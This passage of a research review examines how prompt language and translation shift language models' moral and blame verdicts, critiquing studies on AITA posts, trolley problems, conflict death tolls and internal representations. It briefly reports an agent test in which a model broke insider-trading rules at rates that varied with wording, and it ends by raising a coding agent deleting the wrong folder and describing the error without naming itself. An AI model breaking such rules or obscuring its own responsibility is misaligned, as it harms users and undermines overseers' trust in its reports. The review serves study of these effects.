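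For UniMoral, the flip rates among English, Spanish and Russian were between 9% and 13%. These figures are hard to interpret because a flip rate requires the same case in two languages, and Farid and colleagues describe the cases as independent in each language.

The team had native speakers compare several translation systems on a sample, then chose the one that best preserved the meaning. They also converted some cases into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. Translations of the same case clustered together in every language, which shows that they were still about the same events. But this check would probably not detect a change from *se le rompió* to *rompió*, since both describe a breaking vase. It therefore doesn't show whether translation altered how the cases presented agency or intent.

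In one ETHICS case, the model's verdict differed between languages. The narrator usually exercises with a trainer but has stopped because the trainer is taking a break after overworking. Asked whether this was a reasonable explanation, the model said yes in Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish. It said no in Arabic, reasoning that the trainer could no longer train people effectively and there was no point in continuing with her. The Russian answer interpreted the case in much the same way but treated the trainer's inefficiency as a good reason to stop.

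Across the whole set, Farid and colleagues found that the models' stated reasons varied less between languages than their verdicts did. They took explanations from Qwen3.5-27B, the model with the highest average score, and had Llama-3.3-70B label the ethical theories in them. Utilitarian reasoning, which judges acts by their effects on everyone's wellbeing, had the most weight in five of the six languages, with 38% to 56% of the total. In Hindi, reasoning about duties and rules came first, at 38%. The explanations also tended to go through the same stages, such as identifying the problem and applying an ethical principle. An expert who labelled 40 of the English and Hindi explanations mostly agreed with Llama's labels for the stages and gave the theories similar weights.

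However, the instructions probably produced some of this similarity. Many prompts named the theory the model should use. One described the model as an expert in utilitarian ethics, and another described duty-based ethics as focusing on obligations and rules. A model that follows the same instructions in six languages will write similar explanations in all of them. The comparison with the verdicts is also uneven, because the explanations came from the best-scoring model, while the flip rates combine all 13 models, including those that did badly in Hindi and Arabic.

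If a prompt in Hindi made a model adopt the values of Hindi speakers, those values should help predict its choices. UniMoral allows a test of this because its annotators also completed a questionnaire about their moral concerns. Their concern for care (compassion and avoiding harm) did not significantly predict the models' choices in any of the six languages. Concern for fairness predicted choices in opposite directions in English and Spanish. In Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, none of the five concerns predicted the models' choices.

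This counts against the idea that switching the prompt language makes a model reason like a member of the community that speaks it. The language could still have a weaker influence, because UniMoral has only 194 cases per language and people's answers to a general questionnaire may not predict even their own choices well.

Farid and colleagues also looked for the source of OLMo-2-32B's answers in its training text, which is public. Only about 3% of the text in its English answers matched the training text word for word, and correct answers matched no more often than incorrect ones, so the model was not simply repeating verdicts from that text. Most of the matching web pages were in the language of the answer (97% for English, 89% for Chinese and 85% for Spanish). But a Chinese phrase can hardly match an English page, so this is weak evidence that a prompt in Chinese draws on Chinese moral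 views.

### Trolley problems in 107 languages

An earlier study, *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024), covered far more languages and reached a more reassuring conclusion. It used the Moral Machine, an online experiment that had collected about 40 million human responses. In each case, a self-driving car's brakes fail and it must hit one of two groups. Jin and colleagues wrote 460 such cases in English, used Google Translate to produce versions in 107 languages, and gave them to 19 models of the time, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1.

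For each language, they calculated how often a model saved humans over pets, more lives over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the unfit, and people of high status over people of low status. These six percentages, written as numbers from 0 to 1, form a list *p*, and people's choices form another. The misalignment score is the distance between them:

misalignment = √[(*p*₁ − *h*₁)² + … + (*p*₆ − *h*₆)²]

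Here *p*₁ might be the model's rate of saving humans over pets, and *h*₁ the same rate for human respondents. A score of 0 means identical rates, and the largest possible score is √6, or about 2.45.

Llama 3.1 70B, whose choices were closest to those of humans overall, scored 0.38 in Chinese, 0.54 in Arabic, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish. Its scores were similar in languages with far fewer speakers, such as Luxembourgish (0.37) and Icelandic (0.58). For most models, the score did not correlate significantly with the language's number of speakers. Jin and colleagues concluded that the models did not treat speakers of smaller languages worse in this respect.

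But a model's verdicts can differ from people's by the same amount in two languages and still differ from each other. Suppose people save the younger person in 70% of cases, while a model does so in 90% of the same cases in one language and 50% in another. The model is 20 points from the human rate in both languages, yet its answers differ between the languages in at least 40% of the cases.

Llama 3.1 70B behaved differently across groups of languages. In a group that included Georgian and Filipino, it sometimes saved animals rather than people, which it never did in the other three groups. In another group, which included Hungarian and Kazakh, it hardly favoured fit people over unfit ones.

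The misalignment score can also hide weak ability. A model that cannot parse the question and chooses at random will save women about as often as men, which is fairly close to how people chose. GPT-4o mini had the worst overall score largely because it was so consistent. For example, it always saved humans over animals, while people sometimes did not. A model could therefore get a better score in a language it handles badly than in one it handles well. Random answers would lower an F1 score, which may partly explain why Farid and colleagues found large gaps between languages and Jin and colleagues did not.

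Jin and colleagues also tested five paraphrases of each question in 14 languages on two Llama 3 models. Two paraphrases in the same language received the same answer 81% of the time, a flip rate of about 19%. Farid and colleagues found a similar rate, 18% to 21%, between English and its nearest languages. The two studies used different models and questions, so the similarity may be a coincidence. Still, every translation is also a paraphrase, so part of the flip rate between languages may come from rewording alone. A study can measure that part by including several paraphrases in each language.

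### Prompting in Chinese or assigning a culture

If prompt language acts as a cultural cue, Chinese prompts should move a model towards patterns that psychologists find in East Asia, such as explaining behaviour by the group or the situation, and English prompts should move it towards patterns they find in North America.

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, tested this with eight tasks on which people from the two regions tend to differ. They ran most of the tasks on the American model GPT-4o and the Chinese model ERNIE 4.5, and used the same companies' image generators for two drawing tasks. Each model did each of its tasks 100 times in English and 100 times in Chinese. According to their summary, the effect of prompt language matched the human pattern on only 8 of 18 measures.

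In the task closest to blame, models read about an employee who keeps arriving late and rated ten possible reasons on a seven-point scale. Chinese prompts lowered the average rating for individual causes from 4.74 to 4.68 and raised the rating for collective causes from 2.93 to 3.05. Both changes are in the direction that research on people predicts, but they are tiny. The change in individual causes came from ERNIE alone, and GPT-4o showed no reliable difference. The task also measures how models explain the lateness more than how they assign blame for it.

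On other tasks, the difference between Chinese and English prompts was the reverse of the difference between East Asians and Americans. Asked which two of a seagull, the sky and a dog belong together, East Asians more often choose the seagull and the sky, which are related in a scene, while Americans more often choose the two animals. ERNIE chose pairs like the seagull and the sky less often in Chinese than in English. Both models also mentioned more objects when they described a picture in English, although people from East Asia usually mention more of the background. Hu and colleagues suggest that English prompts simply produce more detailed answers. They call the overall pattern "machine culture", meaning regularities that come from training and do not match any human culture.

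The experiment suggests that a model prompted in Chinese may not judge as Chinese people do. It tested only one model from each country, so it cannot show how Chinese and American models differ in general.

Researchers can also name a culture in the instructions without changing the language of the case. Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) did this in one part of *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, a study of AITA verdicts. Their main experiment changed the gender of the narrator, the other party or both in 11,270 posts. All four models were more likely to blame the narrator when the other party was a woman, which multiplied the odds of blame by 2.7 to 9.2. Making the narrator a woman lowered the odds, but by much less.

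Sharma and colleagues then told the models to answer as people from 19 cultures, using three kinds of instructions on 766 of the posts. The other party's gender still had a significant effect in all 57 combinations of culture and instruction for each of the three models they could analyse. (The fourth almost never blamed the narrator, so too few of its verdicts changed to analyse.) The effect had no clear relation to gender equality in the country concerned. They acknowledge that a model that adopts a national persona may not reason as people in that country do, so the result cannot show that the bias exists in all 19 cultures. It also cannot show how translating the posts would affect the verdicts, because telling a model to answer as a Japanese person is different from writing to it in Japanese.

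An English narrator can write "my neighbour" without revealing the neighbour's gender, but a Spanish translator normally has to choose between *mi vecino* and *mi vecina*. In the main experiment, changing only the other party's gender flipped between 6% and 20.5% of verdicts, depending on the model. A careless translation could therefore change who gets the blame even if the prompt language itself had no effect. Researchers can prevent this by stating everyone's gender in the original and checking that the translation keeps it.

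### Accounts of armed conflict

Prompt language can also change what a model reports as fact. In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in particular airstrikes, using Hebrew and Arabic for Israeli strikes on Gaza, and Turkish and Kurdish for Turkish strikes on alleged members of the Kurdish armed group PKK. They took the dates and places from a database of armed conflict and repeated each question many times.

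On average, GPT-3.5 gave death tolls 34% lower (±11 percentage points) in the attacker's language than in the language of the group attacked. For an attack by Hebrew speakers on Arabic speakers, for example, a toll of 100 in Arabic would become about 66 in Hebrew. GPT-3.5 was also more likely to deny in the attacker's language that the attack had happened, or to report an attack by the other side. A simpler test of GPT-4 showed the same tendency.

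The higher numbers were not necessarily more accurate. Steinert and Kazenwadel compared the answers with Arabic news reports from the days after each strike and found that GPT-3.5's figures in both languages were higher than the reported ones. They suggest that the model could not match each strike to its death toll and instead gave figures from better-known attacks or running totals for the whole conflict. Texts in the language of the targeted group discuss deadly attacks more often, so this error would produce higher numbers in that language.

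Steinert and Kazenwadel acknowledge that the two conflicts may be especially likely to show such an effect, because each side largely uses its own language and the death tolls are often disputed. In a University of Zurich statement, Steinert warned that most users would struggle to notice these differences, and that they could reinforce opposing views of a conflict.

In this study, the prompt's language mainly changed the facts, and sometimes the agent, in the model's reports of attacks by the other side. The researchers did not ask the model who was at fault. A reader who learns of fewer deaths may blame the attacker less, and one who reads that the attack never happened has nobody to blame. If the prompt stated the death toll, the model might still judge the attacker equally harshly in both languages. A test of blame should therefore supply the facts instead of relying on the model to recall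 them.

*Poli-Bias* (2026) supplies the facts in pairs of invented scenarios about conflicts between states. In one, United Nations monitors document that Armenia's armed forces have recruited about 3,500 children from Azerbaijani communities and forced them to fight. The model classifies the conduct under international law, which is closer to judging fault than estimating a death toll is. A second model then scores how unequally the answers treat the two countries. For this pair, Mistral-Small-3.2's answers began almost identically and differed only in the later analysis, so a comparison of opening verdicts could have missed the difference. The scores compare countries rather than prompt languages, so they don't show whether a model would judge Armenia differently in Armenian and in Azerbaijani.

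### Which studies measure blame

Only a few of these studies measure blame, and those that do mostly vary something other than the language of the case. More directly, a study of AITA posts by Li, Kang and De Bie (2025), cited by Sharma and colleagues, found that models' verdicts changed across translations. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* also uses AITA verdicts, and separates the language of the case from the language of the reasoning. Yu and colleagues distinguish blame from responsibility, but neither of these studies' verdict formats does.

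| Study | What the model has to judge | What the answer measures |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | How responsible and how blameworthy each person is | Responsibility and blame, separately |
| Sharma and colleagues | Whether the narrator of a conflict is at fault | Blame |
| *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* | Whether the narrator is "the asshole" | Blame, mixed with whether the act was wrong |
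| Farid and colleagues | Mostly whether an act or excuse is acceptable, and in UniMoral which act to choose | Permissibility and choice |
| Leteno and colleagues | Which of two actions follows a moral norm | Permissibility |
| Jin and colleagues | Whom a self-driving car should save | Choice |
| Hu and colleagues | Why an employee keeps arriving late | Causal explanation |
| Steinert and Kazenwadel | How many people died in an airstrike | Facts |
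| *Poli-Bias* | How to classify a state's conduct in law | Legal judgment, compared between states |

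## Separating the language a model reads from the language it reasons in

A model asked about a case in Chinese usually both reads the case and reasons about it in Chinese. When its verdict differs from the English one, as it often did in Farid and colleagues' tests, either the input language or the reasoning language could be responsible. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026), Nan Li, Bo Kang and Tijl De Bie of Ghent University try to separate the two by adding mismatched conditions, such as an English case with Chinese reasoning.

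One of their examples concerns wealthy parents who refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she first takes a paternity test. She is a recovering addict, and the couple have been together for six months. A model ruled against the parents when it read and reasoned in English, but for them when it did both in Chinese. When it read the case in one language and reasoned in the other, its verdict followed the language of the reasoning.

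### Two languages, four conditions

The English cases are 847 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, and the forum had judged the narrator to be in the wrong in 53.6% of them. The 1,048 Chinese cases come from CMoralEval, which Farid and colleagues also used. Li, Kang and De Bie rewrote the Chinese cases as first-person stories that end with "Am I the asshole?", so that both collections had the same form. The answers from CMoralEval's Chinese annotators go against the narrator in half of these stories. The researchers then had language models translate each collection into the other language.

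Each model answered "Y" if the narrator had acted wrongly or "N" if not, and added a short explanation. Nine of the 13 models completed all four combinations of input language and reasoning language. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini did not reason in Chinese even when told to, and Kimi K2 and Llama 4 Maverick do not write out their reasoning, so these four appear only in the comparison of all-English with all-Chinese prompts.

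To measure each language's effect, the team calculated a model's condemnation rate, the percentage of cases in which it found the narrator in the wrong. If Y(Chinese, English) is the rate for Chinese cases with English reasoning, and so on, the two effects are:

Input effect = ( |Y(Chinese, English) − Y(English, English)| + |Y(Chinese, Chinese) − Y(English, Chinese)| ) / 2

Reasoning effect = ( |Y(English, Chinese) − Y(English, English)| + |Y(Chinese, Chinese) − Y(Chinese, English)| ) / 2

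Suppose a model had these condemnation rates, which are invented:

| | English reasoning | Chinese reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| English case | 40% | 33% |
| Chinese case | 38% | 30% |

Translating the cases from English to Chinese lowers the rate by 2 points when the model reasons in English (40 to 38) and by 3 when it reasons in Chinese (33 to 30). The input effect is the average, 2.5 points. Switching the reasoning from English to Chinese lowers the rate by 7 points for English cases and 8 for Chinese ones, so the average reasoning effect is 7.5 points.

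The formulas take the absolute value of each difference, so a model that becomes harsher counts the same as one that becomes more lenient. Chance alone therefore produces an effect above zero. By a rough calculation, if 18% of the AITA verdicts flipped in random directions, the average effect would still be about 1.2 points.

### More lenient verdicts in Chinese

Most models were more lenient than people in either language. Li, Kang and De Bie (2025), in *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios*, had already found this leniency in five models judging 847 AITA posts. In the larger study, 12 of the 13 models condemned the narrators of the English posts less often than the forum did, and all 13 were more lenient than the Chinese annotators.

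Switching both the case and the reasoning from English to Chinese made the 13 models even more lenient on average. Their mean condemnation rate fell from 39.6% to 33.7% on the AITA cases and from 32.6% to 28.9% on the Chinese ones. But some models became harsher on the AITA cases, including GLM-4.6, Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose rate rose from 51.5% to 61.0%.

Across the nine models tested in all four conditions, changing the reasoning language shifted condemnation rates on the AITA cases by 7.2 points on average, compared with 3.5 points for changing the input language. On the Chinese cases, the figures were 6.9 and 3.3. Li, Kang and De Bie conclude that the language a model writes its reasoning in has about twice the effect of the language it reads.

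The published condemnation rates for each condition do not quite reproduce these averages. Applying the formulas to those rates gives 11.3 points for reasoning and 7.2 for input on the AITA cases, and 6.2 and 2.0 on the Chinese cases. The reasoning effect is still larger in both collections, by a factor of about 1.6 on the AITA cases and 3 on the Chinese cases. Some of the published rates are probably wrong. For example, Grok 4's rate on English AITA posts apparently rose by 19 points when it reasoned in Chinese, but changing the reasoning language reportedly flipped only 12% of its AITA verdicts. A rate can't normally shift by more than the share of verdicts that flip.

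### Net shifts and flipped verdicts

"Twice the effect" refers to net severity, and the number of changed verdicts gives a different picture.

| Measure | Cases | Input language changed | Reasoning language changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net shift in condemnation rate | AITA | 3.5 points | 7.2 points |
| Net shift in condemnation rate | Chinese | 3.3 points | 6.9 points |
| Flip rate | AITA | 18.3% | 17.8% |
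| Flip rate | Chinese | 16.1% | 13.1% |

Averaged over the nine models, changing the input language flipped the verdict on a narrator about as often as changing the reasoning language did, and slightly more often on the Chinese cases.

Net shifts and flip rates differ because flips in opposite directions cancel out. In a separate analysis of eight models on the AITA cases, changing the reasoning language flipped 19.3% of verdicts, and about two thirds of those flips were towards leniency in Chinese. So for every 100 cases, reasoning in Chinese meant that roughly 13 narrators were no longer condemned and 6 newly were, a net shift of 7 points. Translating the case changed nearly as many verdicts, but those changes split more evenly between the two directions. Models also moved in opposite directions, so a regression on all the verdicts found a consistent shift for the reasoning language but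 none for the input language.

The net shift measures whether a model is systematically harsher in one language. The flip rate is more useful to a user who wants to know whether the language could have changed their own verdict, and the input language affects that rate just as much as the reasoning language does.

The average net shift also hides large differences between models. To test whether the result depended on the translator, Li, Kang and De Bie repeated the AITA experiment with Google Translate and eight of the models. The reasoning effect was again about twice the input effect, but mainly because of three models:

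| Model | Input effect (points) | Reasoning effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ernie 4.5 | 6.7 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.8 | 10.4 |
| Nemotron Nano | 0.8 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.5 | 2.4 |

For the other five models, the two effects were close to equal. Reasoning language matters twice as much on average, but this is true of few individual models.

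### Stable priorities, changing severity

A model could become more lenient in Chinese because it weighs moral concerns differently, such as by giving family loyalty more importance. Or it could weigh them the same way but require more before it condemns anyone. Li, Kang and De Bie tested these explanations with Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into a few basic types. They used care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity, and split authority into family and institutional authority because the AITA posts are mostly about families and the Chinese cases are mostly about workplaces and public life.

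Five language models scored how much each concern seemed to guide the narrator, from −2 (acts against it) to +2 (main principle). The team then fitted a regression for each judging model in each condition:

log( P / (1 − P) ) = β₀ + β₁ × care + β₂ × equality + …

Here *P* is the probability that the model condemns the narrator. The intercept, β₀, measures the model's general severity, and each other coefficient measures how much one concern raises or lowers the chance of condemnation.

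Baidu's Ernie 4.5 changed the most. With English AITA cases and English reasoning, its intercept was 0.22, or a 55% chance of condemnation when none of the concerns has any weight. With Chinese reasoning, the intercept fell to −0.73, or a 33% chance. Its coefficient for care barely changed, from −0.759 to −0.753, so narrators trying to protect someone got about the same extra leniency in both languages.

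The order of the coefficients stayed similar between languages, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 across the models (1 would mean an identical order). The team calls this calibration drift without value drift, meaning that a model applies the same priorities more leniently in Chinese. If so, developers could correct the difference by adjusting the model's threshold for condemnation, which should be easier than changing its priorities.

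The stable ranking of coefficients is weaker evidence of stable priorities than the correlation suggests, because some of the scores behind it may not measure the concerns well. Two of the researchers scored 20 stories, many chosen because they were hard, in both languages. Their scores agreed reasonably well with the models' for care (a correlation of 0.65), but not for proportionality (0.13) or equality (−0.27).

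A bias toward one answer letter could also explain the change in severity. "Y" always meant that the narrator was in the wrong, so a model more inclined to answer "N" after a Chinese prompt would appear more lenient. Huang found biases of this kind in English. Researchers could check for one here by reversing the meanings of the letters in half of the cases.

The models' explanations sometimes appeal to different values in different languages. In one case, a couple who have lost their apartment to their child's medical debts move in with the wife's sister, who asks them to stop showering together. In English, a model blamed the sister for imposing "an unnecessary restriction" on guests under great stress. In Chinese, it found her not at fault because homeowners can set basic rules and shared bathing can be awkward "in Chinese family culture". Li, Kang and De Bie argue that the language triggered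 a different moral framework, which is in tension with their finding that priorities stay the same. But they chose this case and two others because the verdict flipped and the scores changed a great deal, so it does not show how often this happens.

### Reasoning in Chinese or playing a Chinese speaker

The story about the shower does not identify the family as Chinese. The model may have mentioned Chinese culture because its instructions described it as a native Chinese speaker. The reasoning effect includes any effect of that assigned identity.

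Li, Kang and De Bie tried to rule this out with 30 stories and three models. One set of instructions told the model to answer in Chinese but apply exactly the same ethical principles as in English. Under these instructions, Ernie's verdicts differed from its English ones 36.7% of the time, compared with 50.0% under the usual Chinese instructions. The figure fell from 28.6% to 25.0% for Qwen and from 11.5% to 7.7% for Claude. With so few stories, the changes for Qwen and Claude seem to come from a single verdict each. The results are compatible with the assigned identity having a large effect or almost none.

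All nine models reasoned in Chinese about English cases almost every time they were told to. They were less consistent when told to reason in English about Chinese text. Six did so more than 90% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4 about three quarters of the time, and Ernie only 37% of the time on the AITA cases and never on the Chinese collection.

Yet Ernie condemned 43.6% of the narrators in the Chinese collection when told to reason in English, and 31.5% when told to reason in Chinese. If the compliance figure is right, it reasoned in Chinese both times, so the language of its reasoning can't explain the 12-point gap, which is probably due to the wording of the instructions.

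Results from the other models support the same conclusion. In the six that mostly followed the instruction to reason in a given language, the effect of reasoning language was 5.2 points and the effect of input language was 3.5. In the three that followed it less often, the effect of reasoning language was 10.7 points. If reasoning in a different language caused the shift, the shift should have been smaller in the models that often failed to switch. Li, Kang and De Bie suggest that models that don't follow the instruction may also be more sensitive to reasoning language, but a strong response to the assigned identity would explain the result at least as well.

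Chinese reasoning was also only about a quarter as long as English reasoning, counted in characters. Shorter reasoning tended to go with lenient verdicts, so the models might have been more lenient in Chinese because they considered the case less thoroughly. But a Chinese character conveys much more information than an English letter, and an ordinary Chinese translation of an English text often has less than a third as many characters, so most of the difference in length could come from the writing system. Comparing reasoning that covers the same number of steps would be a better test.

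The team also examined whether the content of the reasoning mattered. When a model's English and Chinese reasoning about a case were among the most similar, the verdict flipped 14.5% of the time, compared with 19.3% overall. This drop suggests that what a model writes while reasoning explains only part of the difference between languages. The rate fell to 2.9% for pairs whose final explanations were also very similar, but this is weak evidence because a model gives its explanation after its verdict, and explanations of opposite verdicts will naturally differ.

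These results cover only one pair of languages, so the shift might be specific to Chinese or might appear in any language other than English. Li, Kang and De Bie compare the shift to the foreign-language effect in people, but they cannot tell whether that comparison holds without testing a third language.

### What the translations changed

Replacing the original translations with Google Translate's left the ratio between the two effects roughly the same, but may have reduced the overall shift towards leniency. Going from all-English to all-Chinese prompts lowered condemnation by 5.6 points with the original translations and 2.6 points with Google's, though the difference between the two reductions was not statistically significant.

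The original translations also changed more than the language. The researchers had asked for natural, colloquial text with cultural adaptation where appropriate. In one post, the narrator has been watching YouTube clips about a meat smoker. In the Chinese version, the clips are on Little Red Book, a Chinese social network. This detail may suggest to a model that the narrator lives in China, so part of the input effect could come from the apparent setting.

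Whether that is a flaw depends on the purpose of the test. *MET*, which proposes a dataset and method for multilingual moral reasoning, criticises existing test sets for relying on direct translation instead of cultural adaptation. Adapted cases are closer to what Chinese users would write, but to isolate the effect of language, a researcher must keep the platform, place and people the same.

Li, Kang and De Bie did not check how the translations described accidents or whether they kept the grammatical subject. Their input effect may partly come from translations that changed agentive wording to non-agentive wording, and there is no way to tell how many did.

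### No baseline for rephrasing

Each model judged each version of a case once, with settings that made it always choose the most probable next fragment of text. These settings remove most random variation, but the results don't show how many verdicts would have flipped if the researchers had only reworded the case in English.

That number could be large. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that trivial edits to AITA posts flipped 7.5% of verdicts. In a study that translated trolley problems into 107 languages, two paraphrases in the same language received different answers about 19% of the time. That is slightly more than the flip rates here for either the input language or the reasoning language. The tasks and models differ, so one rate can't simply be subtracted from another.

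*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reports a more extreme example from tests of AI agents. Researchers reworded an insider-trading scenario in nine ways that made no moral difference, and the rate at which Qwen3-235B broke the rules varied by 48.7 points. That was among the smaller gaps for models that engaged with the scenario. Because the figure compares the highest and lowest rates, it exaggerates the effect of a typical rewording. It is still relevant here because Qwen3-235B is one of the nine models in the English–Chinese experiment.

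The verdicts flipped roughly as one would expect if any change to the prompt unsettled the same borderline cases. On the AITA posts, changing either the input language or the reasoning language alone flipped about 18% of verdicts, and changing both flipped about 21%. If each change affected different cases, the combined figure should have been much higher. The researchers estimate that around half of the unstable cases are vulnerable to both changes. Those cases might be sensitive to language, or they might be so close that replacing a word with a synonym would also have changed the verdict.

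Random flipping would not consistently shift judgments towards leniency, so the net shift found for reasoning language is more reliable evidence than the flip rates. But the shift might come from the particular wording of the Chinese instructions rather than from the language itself.

### Shared concepts and language-specific layers

Research on how models work internally gives some clues about where language could affect a verdict. Each layer of a model passes on a long list of numbers for every fragment of text. Researchers can compare the numbers a model produces when it reads the same sentence in two languages.

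*LangFIR* (2026) cites earlier work showing that models trained mainly on English convert text into concepts shared across languages in their middle layers, then move towards the words of the output language in later layers. Part of the evidence comes from activation patching, in which researchers copy internal activity from one run of a model into another and see how the output changes. In a 2025 experiment, researchers used this method to change the concept and the language separately.

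Researchers disagree about what the shared stage consists of. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) summarise the debate. Some researchers think that models in effect translate their input into English to reason about it, while others think that models use abstract concepts that are merely closer to English because most of the training text is English. If models do in effect translate, a Chinese case might lose nuances that English can't easily express, but it wouldn't necessarily lose them if models use abstract concepts.

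How much of a model's internal activity two languages share depends on its training. In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) grouped similar patterns of this activity into clusters, which they call concepts. They then compared the clusters activated by English sentences with those activated by their Mandarin translations, scoring the overlap from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). For comparison, they also paired each English sentence with an unrelated Mandarin one.

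| Model | Translations | Unrelated sentences | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.141 | 0.140 | 0.001 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.176 | 0.152 | 0.024 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.244 | 0.201 | 0.043 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.286 | 0.247 | 0.039 |

GPT-2, which learned almost entirely from English, shared almost no meaning between the two languages. The Chinese Qwen models shared the most, though even there most of the overlap also appeared with unrelated sentences. In the Llama and Qwen models, the sharing peaked within the first third of the layers, earlier than the usual account suggests. The method left more than half of the text fragments outside any cluster, so it may have missed some shared concepts.

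Information about which language a text is in seems to become stronger in later layers. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, internal activity differed most between languages in layers 22 to 32, and units that respond to particular languages clustered in layers 24 to 28. But this information is also present in earlier layers. In the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B, Martins and Dunn found that 98% to 99% of Portuguese, Spanish and French sentences were closest to the average for their own language in the first, middle and last layers alike. A classifier could also identify more than 200 languages about equally well from any layer.

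These findings are compatible, because the same list of numbers can represent both a sentence's meaning and its language. But they mean that information about the prompt language is still available while a model processes the content of a case, so the language could act as a cue at any stage.

None of these experiments measured moral judgments, so they don't show whether language-specific late layers explain the larger net effect of reasoning language. If models judged a case with shared concepts and only then put the judgment into words, the output language could affect how severe the judgment sounded. But a reasoning model reads its own reasoning back before it reaches a verdict, so Chinese reasoning also passes through the early and middle layers. Testing the connection would require changing the language signal inside a model and checking whether its verdicts became more lenient.

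### Attention to causes and effects

*Under the Shadow of Babel* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to questions of agency by examining how models process causes. The researchers wrote 400 short chains of events in matching English and Chinese versions. In one, "Once toaster heats, bread toasts, then aroma spreads", the model has to give the final result of the toaster heating. A reversed chain starts with the aroma and works back to the toaster.

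The researchers measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier part of a text while it processes later parts. In Chinese sentences, Qwen1.5-1.8B, a small model, gave the most attention to the cause. In English sentences, its attention was more evenly spread, with somewhat more on the effects. The model also attended more to grammatical subjects in Chinese and more to verbs in English.

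The same model answered about 91% of questions correctly in both English and Chinese when the cause came first. When the effect came first, accuracy fell to 88.5% in English and about 77% in Chinese. Wang and colleagues argue that the model had learned a cause-first pattern from Chinese text and applied it even to sentences that began with the effect.

| Model | English, cause first | English, reversed | Chinese, cause first | Chinese, reversed |
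|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 91.0% | 88.5% | 91.2% | 76.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 95.8% | 93.8% | 88.5% | 81.5% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 93.2% | 95.5% | 93.5% | 95.5% |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 96.8% | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 95.5% | 97.0% | 92.2% | 96.2% |

The larger Qwen models did not have this problem and were slightly more accurate when the order was reversed. Rigidly looking for causes in one place therefore seems more typical of weaker models than of Chinese.

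The link to blame is even less certain. Objects such as toasters bear no responsibility, and a model can attend to a word without giving it weight in the answer. If more attention to causes led to more blame for whoever caused the harm, models should be harsher in Chinese, but Li, Kang and De Bie found that most were more lenient.

### A design that isolates grammar

An experimenter could add wording as a third factor to test whether the grammar used to describe an accident matters separately from the language. Every case would have an agentive and a non-agentive version in each language. In Chinese, these could be *tā dǎsuì-le huāpíng* (she hit-broke vase) and *huāpíng suì-le* (vase broke). Two wordings, two input languages and two reasoning languages make eight conditions. Each version should state, in the same words, that the guest's elbow hit the vase and that she did not mean to hit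 it.

Suppose that a model then gave these average blame ratings on a seven-point scale, again invented:

| | Agentive | Non-agentive |
|---|---|---|
| English case | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Chinese case | 4.6 | 3.8 |

If a translator had turned the agentive English version into the non-agentive Chinese one, blame would have fallen by 1.2 points, and a researcher might have attributed the whole drop to the change of language. The full table shows that wording accounts for 0.8 points and language for 0.4. The analysis should keep the signs of these differences, because agentive wording is predicted to shift blame in a particular direction.

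Wording could also affect blame more in one language than in the other. For example, the agentive version might raise blame by 0.8 points in English but only 0.2 in Chinese. That could happen if a model had learned which wording is usual in each language.

Native speakers would therefore need to judge every version before the models do. They should rate how natural it sounds, how likely they would be to describe the accident that way, and whether it suggests intent or carelessness. For example, the Chinese verb *dǎsuì* contains the word for hitting, so a literal translation sounds violent, but only Chinese speakers can say whether the verb sounds violent to them. If native speakers find one version stilted, a model's verdict might change because of the awkward wording.

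Each version also needs several paraphrases in the same language that keep the same person or object as the subject. Differences among these paraphrases provide a baseline for judging the differences between wordings and between languages. Running each prompt several times would show how much of the remaining variation is random.

Researchers should tell the model only to "write your reasoning in Chinese", without also telling it that it is a native speaker. To study the effect of the assigned identity, they can vary it separately, for instance by telling the model that it is a native Chinese speaker but should reason in English. They should also exclude or separately analyse any answers in which the model reasoned in the wrong language.

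A study can add languages without testing every combination of input and reasoning language. Li, Kang and De Bie point out that *n* languages need only 3*n* − 2 combinations, which is 10 instead of 16 for four languages. Spanish and Japanese would be obvious additions, because most of the human research on describing accidents compares them with English.

Closely related languages would allow an even stricter test of language as a cue. Martins and Dunn collected sentences identical in Spanish and Portuguese, such as *Este documento será publicado esta semana* ("This document will be published this week"). An experimenter could place an ambiguous sentence like this after a neutral Spanish or Portuguese introduction and ask for a verdict. The description of the event would be identical in both versions, so neither grammar nor translation could explain a difference in verdicts. Describing a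 whole accident this way would be difficult, but a case needs only one sentence about what happened.

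## How models assign fault for their own errors

In the experiments so far, models judged people, such as contestants in a game show or the narrators of Reddit posts. Users also ask models about the models' own mistakes. Someone whose coding agent has deleted the wrong folder will probably ask it why, and the agent will give a cause, such as carelessness or a vague instruction. Its wording will also either say who did it, as in "I deleted the folder", or leave that out, as in "the folder was deleted".

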